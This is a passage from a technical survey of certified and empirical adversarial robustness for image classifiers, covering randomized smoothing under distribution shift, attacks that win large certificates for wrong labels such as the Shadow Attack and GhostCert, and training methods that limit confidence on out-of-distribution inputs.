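Alhamoud and colleagues trained classifiers on tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth. Certified accuracy dropped four times as much as it did on PACS. They also tested adversarially trained networks, which have no certificate, against AutoAttack with changes of up to 2/255. The last column below is the second accuracy divided by the first.

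| Test images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Share of correct labels that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, familiar styles | 92.8% | 76.0% | 82% |
| PACS, unseen style | 75.3% | 56.7% | 75% |
| Tissue, familiar hospitals | 95.3% | 83.3% | 87% |
| Tissue, unseen hospital | 91.4% | 61.0% | 67% |
| Wildlife cameras, familiar locations | 71.6% | 52.9% | 74% |
| Wildlife cameras, unseen location | 27.5% | 4.0% | 14% |

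On PACS, most of the loss comes from wrong predictions, and the correct ones are almost as stable as before. At the hospital, by contrast, accuracy fell by only four points, but attacks changed far more of the correct predictions, which an ordinary accuracy test would not have measured. At the new wildlife location, both accuracy and stability fell sharply. Robustness carries over in some settings, but these results don't support a general rule.

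Visual similarity did not predict how well certificates transferred either. Alhamoud and colleagues compared domains using a standard distance between sets of images. Photographs were the furthest from the other three styles, yet certificates transferred to them best. In one test, which certified labels against sideways shifts of the image, the average certified radius was higher on unseen photographs than on the training styles. An operator therefore has to measure certified accuracy on labelled examples from the new domain.

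### Certificates for a known kind of change

If the operator knows what kind of change to expect, smoothing can use random versions of that change in place of pixel noise. For example, rotating an image by many random angles and taking a vote can certify the label for a range of angles. *GSmooth* (2022) applies this approach to changes such as blur, and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions it tested. It also presents the fact that its accuracy under attack was always above its certified accuracy as evidence that the certificate is tight. But this would be true of any valid certificate, however loose, so tightness has to be judged by the size of the gap between the two accuracies.

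These certificates still apply to one image at a time. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy over a whole distribution of changed images. It measures the change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the original examples must move to produce the new distribution. The limit applies only if the examples keep their labels when they move.

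Their classifier applies one random transformation to each input and labels the result, without a majority vote. For Gaussian noise of level σ, the accuracies on the original and the shifted distribution differ by at most

ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where ε is the Wasserstein distance. The proof has two steps. If an input moves by a distance d, the overlap between the two clouds of random versions limits the change in its probability of a correct label to ψ(d). The function ψ rises ever more slowly with distance, so the average of ψ(d) over all inputs cannot exceed ψ of the average distance.

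The table applies the formula to a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original distribution.

| Average shift | Largest possible loss of accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 10 points | 80% |
| 0.5σ | 20 points | 70% |
| 1σ | 38 points | 52% |
| 2σ | 68 points | 22% |

Kumar and colleagues apply this to changes of colour balance, hue, and brightness with saturation. They measure distance by the settings of the transformation, such as how far the red channel is turned up, so a large change in pixel values can still count as small. In two cases, the guarantee does not weaken with distance. Rotating all hues by a uniformly random angle makes the classifier's accuracy independent of any earlier hue rotation. Choosing one colour channel at random and rescaling it to full brightness removes any change of colour balance, and this gave a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10.

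The bound works only if the kind of shift is specified in advance, because it assigns an infinite distance to every image that the chosen transformation cannot produce. If even one image in a thousand has changed in some other way, the average distance is infinite and the guaranteed accuracy is zero. The method also requires that applying two transformations in a row be equivalent to applying one whose settings are the sum of theirs. Colour scaling meets this condition, but fog has no such simple description, and Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

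Pixel distance is finite for any change and could replace the transformation settings, but natural shifts are very large by this measure. A brightness increase of 0.1 gives an average distance of 5.5, at which the bound for σ = 0.5 allows accuracy to fall by almost 100 percentage points.

A bound on average accuracy also gives little protection against an attacker who controls a small share of the inputs. If the attacker moves 1% of the images by 10 units each and leaves the rest unchanged, the average distance over all images is 0.1. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5, the bound then limits the loss of accuracy to 8 percentage points. The model can misclassify all the attacked images without violating the bound, because they account for a loss of at most 1 point.

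### Removing what does not resemble the data

Another approach moves the noisy inputs back towards the training data before the classifier labels them. Projected smoothing does this with a fixed linear map (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023, *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*). The method finds the principal components of the training images, which are the directions in which they vary most, and reduces each input to its coordinates along the first p of them. It then adds noise to these p numbers, reconstructs an image from each noisy copy, and takes a vote on the classifier's labels.

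If the vote certifies a radius of R in the p retained coordinates, the label stays the same for every change whose retained part is no longer than R, however long the discarded part is. With two of three dimensions retained, the certified region would be an infinitely long cylinder instead of a ball. On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 of 3,072 directions, so the certificate sets no limit on changes in the other 2,622. Accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for standard smoothing.

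Unprotected networks are vulnerable to attacks along the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues restricted projected gradient descent to low-variance directions that account for only 1% of the variation in CIFAR-10. The restricted attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one when it could change each pixel by roughly four times as much, and people could still easily recognise the images.

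Pfrommer and colleagues also report that the median volume of the certified region is about 10¹²⁰⁰ times that of standard smoothing. Over 3,072 dimensions, this is an average factor of only about 2.5 per dimension. Within the retained directions, the radii were similar to those of standard smoothing.

Many natural changes also occur along those directions. The strongest principal components of photographs are mostly smooth, low-frequency patterns, so projection leaves changes in brightness or added fog largely intact. It mainly removes fine detail, which noise-trained classifiers are already fairly insensitive to.

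### What a denoiser does to unfamiliar inputs

Diffusion denoisers can follow the curved shape of the data more closely than a linear projection, but they make errors of their own. The denoiser estimates the noise in a single step and subtracts its estimate. If the true noise is σu and the estimate is σû, the classifier receives

x + σ(u − û)

in place of the original image x. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an estimation error of a tenth of the noise's length leaves the image 2.8 units from the original, more than the usual certified radius.

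Hedayatnia and colleagues measured how much such errors reduce certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their figures come from 500 test images and have a standard error of about two percentage points.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Denoiser and unmodified classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
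| Denoiser and classifier trained on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Denoiser and training on misleading noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Training the classifier on denoised images nearly doubled its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, even though the test photographs resembled the denoiser's training data. SmoothAdv, which uses no denoiser, still did best at the smallest radius.

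For an input unlike the training data, even a perfect denoiser can be misleading. Suppose the clean data consist of two equally common points, (−1, 0) with the label "left" and (1, 0) with the label "right". The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error turns a noisy point (y₁, y₂) into

(tanh(y₁/σ²), 0),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The second coordinate has no influence on the result. With σ = 0.5, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 10) both receive 84% of the votes for "right" and a certified radius of 0.5, although the second input is ten units from anything in the data. The input (3, 10) does even better. Nearly all its noisy copies become almost exactly (1, 0), so the classifier sees a perfect training example and the vote is practically unanimous.

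The step that removes an attacker's off-manifold perturbation also removes the evidence that the input is far from the training data. Some detection methods use the size of the correction to flag such inputs, but the smoothing algorithm counts only the predicted labels.

A real denoiser may not behave like the ideal one on such inputs. It is a neural network trained on noisy versions of a particular set of images, and on other images it may leave much of the noise in place or add details from familiar objects. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who introduced diffusion denoising to smoothing in 2022, called its errors "hallucination after denoising". Hedayatnia and colleagues measured the mismatch on CIFAR-10 with a denoiser trained on the same dataset, so it could be larger on unfamiliar inputs.

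## Attacks that end outside the certified radius

A certificate covers the inputs around the one the classifier receives. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat before submitting it, the smoothed classifier computes a certificate for the altered picture. The original picture has its own certificate, but the operator never sees it.

The four-pixel toy classifier shows how an attacker can use this. The cat image (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) has a certified radius of 0.2. Moving every pixel by 0.3 against the weights gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7), which is 0.6 from the original and so outside its certified ball. The new score is −1.6, so the label is "dog", with a certified radius of 0.4. Both certificates are valid, but if a person still sees a cat in the new image, the wrong label has twice the certified radius that the right label had.

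Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, because an input inside both would need two labels. An attacker who starts from an image with radius R and wants a wrong label with radius R′ must therefore move the image by at least R + R′. If σ = 0.5 and each image's label gets 99% of the votes, this minimum is 2.3 units, or 1.5 grey levels out of 255 per pixel when the attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image. The certificates therefore do not rule out changes that nobody would notice, though a given base classifier may not have an error that close.

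### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, appear to have been the first to attack the label and the certificate together. Their Shadow Attack searches for a change that makes the base classifier give the same wrong label to 400 noisy copies of the altered image. It sets no limit on the length of the change. Instead, it keeps the change inconspicuous with three penalties:

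- a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels of the change, which keeps it smooth;
- a penalty on its average size in each colour channel, which limits the overall shift in brightness and colour;
- a penalty on differences between its red, green and blue parts, so that it lightens or darkens pixels without tinting them.

The resulting change resembles soft shading, which can have a large ℓ2 norm and still be hard to notice. It is also low-frequency, the kind of change that reduced certified radii most in the corruption tests by Sun and colleagues.

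The attack tries each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result. It found an adversarial example for every test image on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. A stricter version, which changes all three colour channels identically, succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the mean certified radii of the original and attacked images.

| Dataset | σ | Original images | Attacked images |
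|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average across their models and noise levels. This is true on CIFAR-10 but not in two of the three ImageNet rows. The attack may be weaker on ImageNet because they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, to save computation. A full search would probably find larger radii.

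Rejecting images with small certified radii would not reliably stop these attacks. If the radii at σ = 0.5 roughly follow a bell curve with the reported means and standard deviations, a rule that accepts only radii above 0.5 would accept about 45% of the original CIFAR-10 images and 86% of the attacked ones. On ImageNet it would accept about 69% of the originals and 27% of the attacked images. The rule would therefore be counterproductive on CIFAR-10. It would help somewhat on ImageNet, but more than a quarter of the attacks would still pass, and the attacker did not search all the classes.

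Even with SmoothAdv, a stronger training method, attacked images still had a larger mean certified radius than the original images on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 (0.65 compared with 0.60).

Nor does the problem depend on random sampling. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks certified by interval bound propagation, which is deterministic. For nine small CIFAR-10 networks certified against changes of 2/255 per pixel value, an average of 42% of the original images received the right label with a certificate. After the attack, 46% received a wrong label with a certificate. (The text of the paper puts the second figure at roughly 15%, but its table of error rates implies 46%.)

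### Shorter changes with equally large certificates

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attack can produce false labels with large certificates without making changes as long as the Shadow Attack's. The paper's attack, GhostCert, alters only parts of the image. One tool divides the image into objects and regions, and another estimates which areas influence the label most. GhostCert selects the five regions that overlap most with the influential areas and runs projected gradient descent inside them. It averages the loss over noisy copies and limits the ℓ2 length of the change to between 2 and 10.

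In one ImageNet example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed the image by 13.3 units and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label. GhostCert changed it by 4 units and obtained 1.23, also for a wrong label. Certification used 1,000 noisy copies, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If the example used that noise level, every noisy copy received the wrong label.

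Vo and colleagues tested three defences on 100 correctly classified images each: a single smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large image classifier. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly all images and the Shadow Attack on about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Against DensePure, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the allowed perturbation length. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the strongest of the three defences.

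The success rates without a required label may overstate how often the attack obtains a false certificate, because the extended version of the paper counts an attack as successful whenever the classifier does not certify the original label, including when it abstains. The success rates for a particular wrong label avoid this problem because they count only certificates for that label.

Abstentions can be useful to an attacker, because a change too short to produce a false certificate can still deprive the operator of an answer. In GhostCert attacks aimed at a particular label on the single network at σ = 0.5, a change of length 2 made the classifier abstain on 84% of the images, and a change of length 10 made it abstain on 45%.

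The evidence that people would miss these changes is weaker. In a user study, participants chose GhostCert's image as more natural than the Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time. Both images in each pair were altered, so the study does not measure how often people would notice that an image had been altered. The choice of regions also matters less than one would expect from the description of the method. On 20 images, a mask of randomly chosen pixels did as well as GhostCert's at length 10 when any wrong label counted as success, but when only one label counted, GhostCert succeeded on six images and the random mask on one.

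### Certificates as a guide for attackers

The Shadow Attack and GhostCert try to obtain a large certificate for a wrong label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, first posted in 2023, use certificates for a different purpose, which is to find short attacks quickly. Their certification-aware attack has two stages:

1. While the label is still right, the attacker skips the certified ball, since it contains no adversarial examples. Each step goes just beyond its edge, in the direction that most reduces the lead of the most common label.
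2. Once the label is wrong, the certificate of the altered image marks a ball in which every image also has that wrong label. The attacker moves back towards the original by almost the full radius, computes a new certificate and repeats.

In the toy example, the altered image lies 0.6 from the original, and its wrong label is certified within a radius of 0.4. The attacker can therefore move the image 0.39 back towards the original and keep the wrong label. The image is then almost at the decision boundary, with a remaining change of length 0.21, compared with 0.20 for the shortest change that alters the label.

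The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent at σ = 0.5. The last three columns give medians over successful attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Length of change | Excess over certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, certification-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.2 s |
| ImageNet, certification-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.5 s |
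| ImageNet, projected gradient descent | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.5 s |

On CIFAR-10, using certificates makes the attack four times as fast and the typical change about 10% smaller. The reduction is larger on ImageNet but harder to interpret, because the certification-aware attack failed on more images. If these were the harder ones, leaving them out lowers its median. Its success rate also fell on CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, to 59% at σ = 1.0, compared with 98% for projected gradient descent.

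The attacker needs considerable access. Cullen and colleagues assume the attacker knows σ and can compute gradients through the vote, although in some conditions the attack still helped when the attacker overestimated σ by half. They advise operators to keep both radii and vote shares secret, because anyone with the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius. They did not test how well this works. Secrecy would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the model, and it would prevent honest users from seeing the certificates.

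### What the radius reveals about an attack

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that a certificate gives no information about whether an input is clean or attacked. A certified radius may be the distance from a clean image to an adversarial one, from an adversarial image to a clean one, or from one adversarial image to another with a different wrong label. In each case the algorithm counts votes around the image it receives and applies the same formula.

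This is correct about what the theorem guarantees, because the certificate must be the same if an attacker and a camera produce exactly the same image. But it is too strong as a claim about statistical evidence. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the Shadow Attack's images had smaller radii on average than the originals, so a small radius was some evidence of that attack. However, an attacker who knows the operator relies on this evidence can search for a larger radius, as GhostCert's results show.

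The certificate implies that if someone changed the image by less than the certified radius, the change did not alter the smoothed classifier's label. But the classifier may have mislabelled the original too, or the image may have been changed by more than the radius.

### How far the defenders' replies go

None of these attacks contradicts a theorem, as Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both acknowledge. Certificates can, however, be false for other reasons. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) found a coding error in an earlier certifier based on Lipschitz constants. When all the scores were equal, the program certified the label at any distance, although the correct radius was zero. An attacker with access to the network could find such inputs by gradient descent. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023)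 describes attackers who manipulate the random number generator behind the smoothing noise, so that the vote produces a false radius. Better software can prevent both failures, but not the Shadow Attack, which does not depend on a false certificate.

The reply is therefore a complete defence of the mathematics, but it does not help an operator who takes a large radius as a sign that the label is right. Researchers have encouraged that reading. Even Ghiasi and colleagues introduce certificates as a guarantee that the input "is not adversarially manipulated", before showing how little that guarantee covers.

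Certificates still limit attacks on correctly classified inputs. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 64% at a radius of 1.0, no current or future attack that moves each test image by less than 1.0 can make it misclassify more than 36% of them, apart from sampling error.

The difficulty is that certifying a large radius requires a lot of noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, a radius of 4, the length of GhostCert's change in the example above, requires a noise level of at least 1.05 even if the vote is unanimous. Protection also weakens soon after the radius ends. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* reports that Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a basic form of projected gradient descent and found adversarial examples for 17% of the images within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% within twice the radius. A stronger attack could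 only raise these figures. If the attacker starts from an unrelated input, there is no correctly classified original for a certificate to protect.

Another response is to certify the large changes that attackers are likely to use, such as rotations, over a range of settings, such as angles. *TSS* (2020) and *GSmooth* do this. However, the Shadow Attack chooses its shading separately at every pixel, so a few settings cannot describe it. An attacker can also apply one of the certified transformations beyond its certified range and obtain a certificate there, just as with pixel noise.

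### Can the operator detect large changes?

Defenders can also argue that long changes should be easier to detect. Certificates can themselves serve as a detector with a guarantee. Suppose the operator accepts an image only if its certified radius is at least T, and the original image is accepted with the right label. Any change shorter than 2T then leads to the right label or a rejection, because the certified balls around two accepted images with different labels cannot overlap.

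However, the operator must also reject ordinary images with small radii. The table shows the effect, calculated from the best ImageNet results of Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Smallest radius accepted | Longest change covered | Ordinary images accepted with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 29% |

To guarantee its predictions against changes of length 4, a classifier would have to reject or mislabel about six in ten ordinary images, and the guarantee would apply only to attacks on the rest.

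A different kind of detector is unlikely to do much better if it must catch every change up to a given size. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. If the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds if the attacker moved the original by at most ε/2, because the detector accepts the original. The image it finds is at most ε from the original, so its label must be right.

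The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof does not rule out good detectors. But Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computation does, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim of very robust detection should therefore be as surprising as the corresponding claim about classification. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

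Earlier work also gives reason for caution about detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) bypassed ten detection methods, and many detectors failed even when the attacker did not know about them. A detector that misses some changes can still be useful. One trained to recognise smooth shading might stop today's Shadow Attack, but an attacker who knows about it can add a penalty for being detected to the attack's loss function.

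### The same attacker against a gradient penalty

A gradient-regularised network produces no certificate, so the attacker only has to change the network's label. The search also takes much less computation. The Shadow Attack processes 400 noisy copies of the image at each of 300 steps, or 120,000 copies for every wrong class. A gradient-regularised network labels an image in a single pass, so the same 300 steps would need only 300 copies.

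The gradient penalty does little to protect against a long change, because the local bound on the loss contains the term ½Cε², where C is the curvature and ε is the length of the change. With a gradient of length 0.1 and C = 2, the bound allows a change of length 4 to raise the loss by as much as 16.4. A gradient of zero would reduce this only to 16, and a rise of 1 was enough to change the label in the earlier example.

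Without a certified radius, neither the model's confidence nor the size of its gradient is a reliable substitute. An attacker can keep altering the image past the decision boundary until the network is confident in the wrong label, and can add a term to the search that favours a small gradient at the final image. Even on unaltered photographs, a small gradient was a poor sign of correctness in the experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

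Unlike adversarial training, training with a gradient penalty does not use a fixed attack size. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested penalised networks against increasingly large changes, accuracy fell to zero. Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet network rarely had the correct label among its top five when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A change of that size can have an ℓ2 length of 12.2, close to the 13.3 of the Shadow Attack example.

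These attacks could alter each pixel independently, whereas the Shadow Attack has to keep its changes smooth. Their success shows that penalised networks make errors at such distances, but not how many of those errors an attacker could reach with inconspicuous shading. Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. ran their attacks only on certified models. If the Shadow Attack failed against a penalised network, the tester would have to rule out gradient masking, because the attack relies on gradients.

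## Confident predictions far from the data and training against them

An attacker using the Shadow Attack or GhostCert has to search for an input that gets a confident wrong label. Far enough from the training data, an attacker hardly needs to search, because a ReLU network labels nearly every input there with almost full confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks behave this way and proposed a training method to counter it.

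### Why confidence grows with distance

Multiplying every pixel of the toy cat image (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) by a number α changes the cat score from 0.8 to 0.8α, so the confidence in "cat" rises from 69% at α = 1 to 98% at α = 5 and 99.97% at α = 10. At α = 10 the input is (6, 4, 6, 4), although a pixel value of 1 is already white. This input looks no more like a cat than the original. The confidence is higher because a linear score measures only distance from the decision boundary, and this input is further away.

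The theorem extends this to ReLU networks with any number of classes. For almost every input x, the network's highest confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function plus a constant.
2. A ray from the origin cannot leave a convex region and return to it later. It therefore passes through each region at most once, and after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good.
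3. In that last region, the logit of class k at αx is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x gains a lead over every other class that grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns this lead into a confidence close to 1.

"Almost every" leaves out the rays on which two classes tie for the largest vₖ · x. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have the same vₖ in any region, which Hein and colleagues expect to be true of any normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases the α needed to reach a given confidence.

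Radial basis networks behave differently because they compute each logit as a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training input xₗ. Far from the data, all these terms approach zero, so the logits become nearly equal and each of K classes gets a confidence of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far the input must be from the data for this to happen. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every confidence lies between 9% and 11% once the input is 2.2 units from the nearest training example.

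The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, so α cannot grow without limit. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a normally trained network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images, so valid images can be far enough from the data for the problem to arise.

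### Why smoothing and gradient penalties do not remove the effect

A gradient penalty can reduce the slope of the logits, but the theorem applies as long as the slope is not zero. With two labels, a confidence of 99.9% requires a score of 6.9. If the score rises from zero by 4 per unit of distance, it reaches 6.9 after 1.7 units, and if it rises by 1 per unit, it takes 6.9 units. Even a network with a known Lipschitz constant can therefore become arbitrarily confident far from the data. The penalty also acts only at the training inputs, so the slope in the outermost regions may not shrink at all.

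Nor can an operator detect these inputs by looking for large gradients, because softmax saturates there.

Randomized smoothing adds noise of a fixed size, while the leading class's advantage keeps growing along the ray. For almost every ray, the last region also widens with distance, so nearly all the noisy copies eventually fall inside it and receive the same label. For the toy input (6, 4, 6, 4) and σ = 0.5, the score is 8 and the noise gives it a standard deviation of only 2, so 99.997% of the copies receive the label "cat". The true distance to the boundary is 2, slightly more than the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify.

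Training with noise does not help either, because it teaches the network to give the original label even to noisy copies that look like static. To lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, training has to include such inputs and penalise confidence on them.

### Adversarial confidence enhancing training

Hein and colleagues call their method adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images with the usual loss. For the other half, ACET proceeds as follows:

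1. It makes noise images, half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing random values. It then blurs them and stretches their contrast, so that they contain some larger shapes.
2. Starting from each noise image, it runs 40 steps of projected gradient descent to find the nearby image on which the network is most confident in any class. Each pixel value may change by up to 0.3.
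3. It adds the logarithm of that highest confidence to the loss. This term is smallest when all the classes have equal confidence.

A simpler version, CEDA, omits the second step and penalises confidence only on the noise images. The table gives each CIFAR-10 network's average confidence in its predicted label, which would ideally be 10% for unfamiliar images.

| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
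|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise after an attack on confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

ACET did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. Comparing it with CEDA shows that the attack step is necessary, because a network can have low confidence on every noise image tested and still be almost certain about nearby images. But ACET's low confidence did not extend to photographs of unfamiliar objects, which resemble the training photographs much more than noise does.

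The result on adversarial examples is weaker than it looks. A common measure of detection is the AUC, the share of pairs of one ordinary and one unwanted image in which the ordinary image gets the higher confidence. ACET's AUC for adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 was 51%, and guessing gives 50%, so a confidence threshold would hardly have separated them from ordinary images.

The theorem still applies because an ACET network is a ReLU network. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

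### Training on attacks against both kinds of image

ACET does not attack ordinary images during training, and ordinary adversarial training does not attack off-distribution ones. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combine the two in a method called RATIO. Its loss has one term for each kind of image:

- for a training image, the highest cross-entropy that an attack of ℓ2 length up to ε₁ can cause, given the correct label;
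- for an off-distribution image, the highest cross-entropy that an attack of length up to ε₂ can cause, given a target of equal confidence in all classes.

They took the off-distribution images, including those for their version of ACET, from a collection of 80 million small photographs instead of generating noise. Outlier exposure, which is also in the table, trains the model to have equal confidence in every class on such photographs but does not attack them. The last two columns are averages over several off-distribution test sets.

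| CIFAR-10 training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, length 0.5 | AUC | AUC under attack, length 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training, ε₁ = 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| RATIO, ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = 1 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

An AUC of 1.6% means that the attacked off-distribution images almost always got higher confidence than ordinary ones. Adversarial training keeps labels stable near the data but largely leaves this weakness in place, which supports treating stability and appropriate uncertainty as separate properties. With RATIO, training on off-distribution images also improved robustness on ordinary ones. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this training stops irrelevant features from affecting the confidence. The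 benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, where RATIO had an AUC under attack of 54.5% and an accuracy of 74.4%, compared with an accuracy of 81.5% after standard training.

All the figures under attack are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained ACET with different photographs and attacked it with more steps and more starting points. Its AUC against house numbers fell from 99.3% to 4.6%, although each pixel value could change by only 0.01. ACET's training was unreliable and sometimes produced almost no robustness. Tests under attack are also prone to gradient masking, because these methods train the confidence around off-distribution images to be flat.

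### Proving that confidence stays low

A proven upper limit on confidence avoids this difficulty. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtain one with interval bound propagation. If every pixel value may change by up to ε, the ranges that this method tracks through the network give an upper limit Uₖₗ on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. The confidence in class k is then at most

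1 / Σₗ exp(−Uₖₗ),

where the sum includes l = k, with Uₖₖ = 0. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, no confidence can exceed 23%.

Their training method, GOOD, minimises a simplified form of this limit on off-distribution photographs. For one CIFAR-100 image of a chimpanzee, the trained model's confidence in every CIFAR-10 class is guaranteed to stay below 22.7% as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.01.

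On CIFAR-10, some of the off-distribution training images showed CIFAR-10 objects, so applying the limit to all of them forced the network to lower its confidence on ordinary images too. Its AUC without attack against CIFAR-100 fell to 70%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained another version, GOOD₈₀, that applies the limit only to the easiest 80% of the images. Its AUC without attack was 86%, but the guaranteed AUC, which uses the proven upper limit on confidence for each off-distribution image instead of the actual confidence, fell from 54% to 42%. On house numbers, which are easier to tell apart from photographs, the fully certified network had a guaranteed AUC of 97% against CIFAR-100, even with changes of up to 0.03.

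Interval bounds become loose in deep networks, which limits GOOD's accuracy. Meinke and colleagues solve this with a design called ProoD, which leaves the classifier unrestricted and adds a small second network, the discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that x belongs to the classifier's task. ProoD's confidence in class k is

q(x) · pₖ(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K,

where pₖ(x) is the classifier's own confidence and K is the number of classes. Since pₖ(x) is at most 1, an upper limit on q is enough to limit the combined confidence. If q cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere near an image and there are ten classes, the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 19%, however confident the classifier is.

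ProoD also changes the architecture so that the theorem on ReLU networks does not apply. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. Along a ray, each input eventually stays constant or grows without limit. If at least one grows, as happened in every case Meinke and colleagues checked, the discriminator's score falls to minus infinity. Then q tends to zero, and the combined confidence tends to 1/K.

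The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the off-distribution data and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. ATOM is a method related to ACET that selects its off-distribution training images from a large pool.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC without attack | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | none |
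| ACET, retrained | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | none |
| ATOM, retrained | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | none |
| GOOD₈₀, retrained | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

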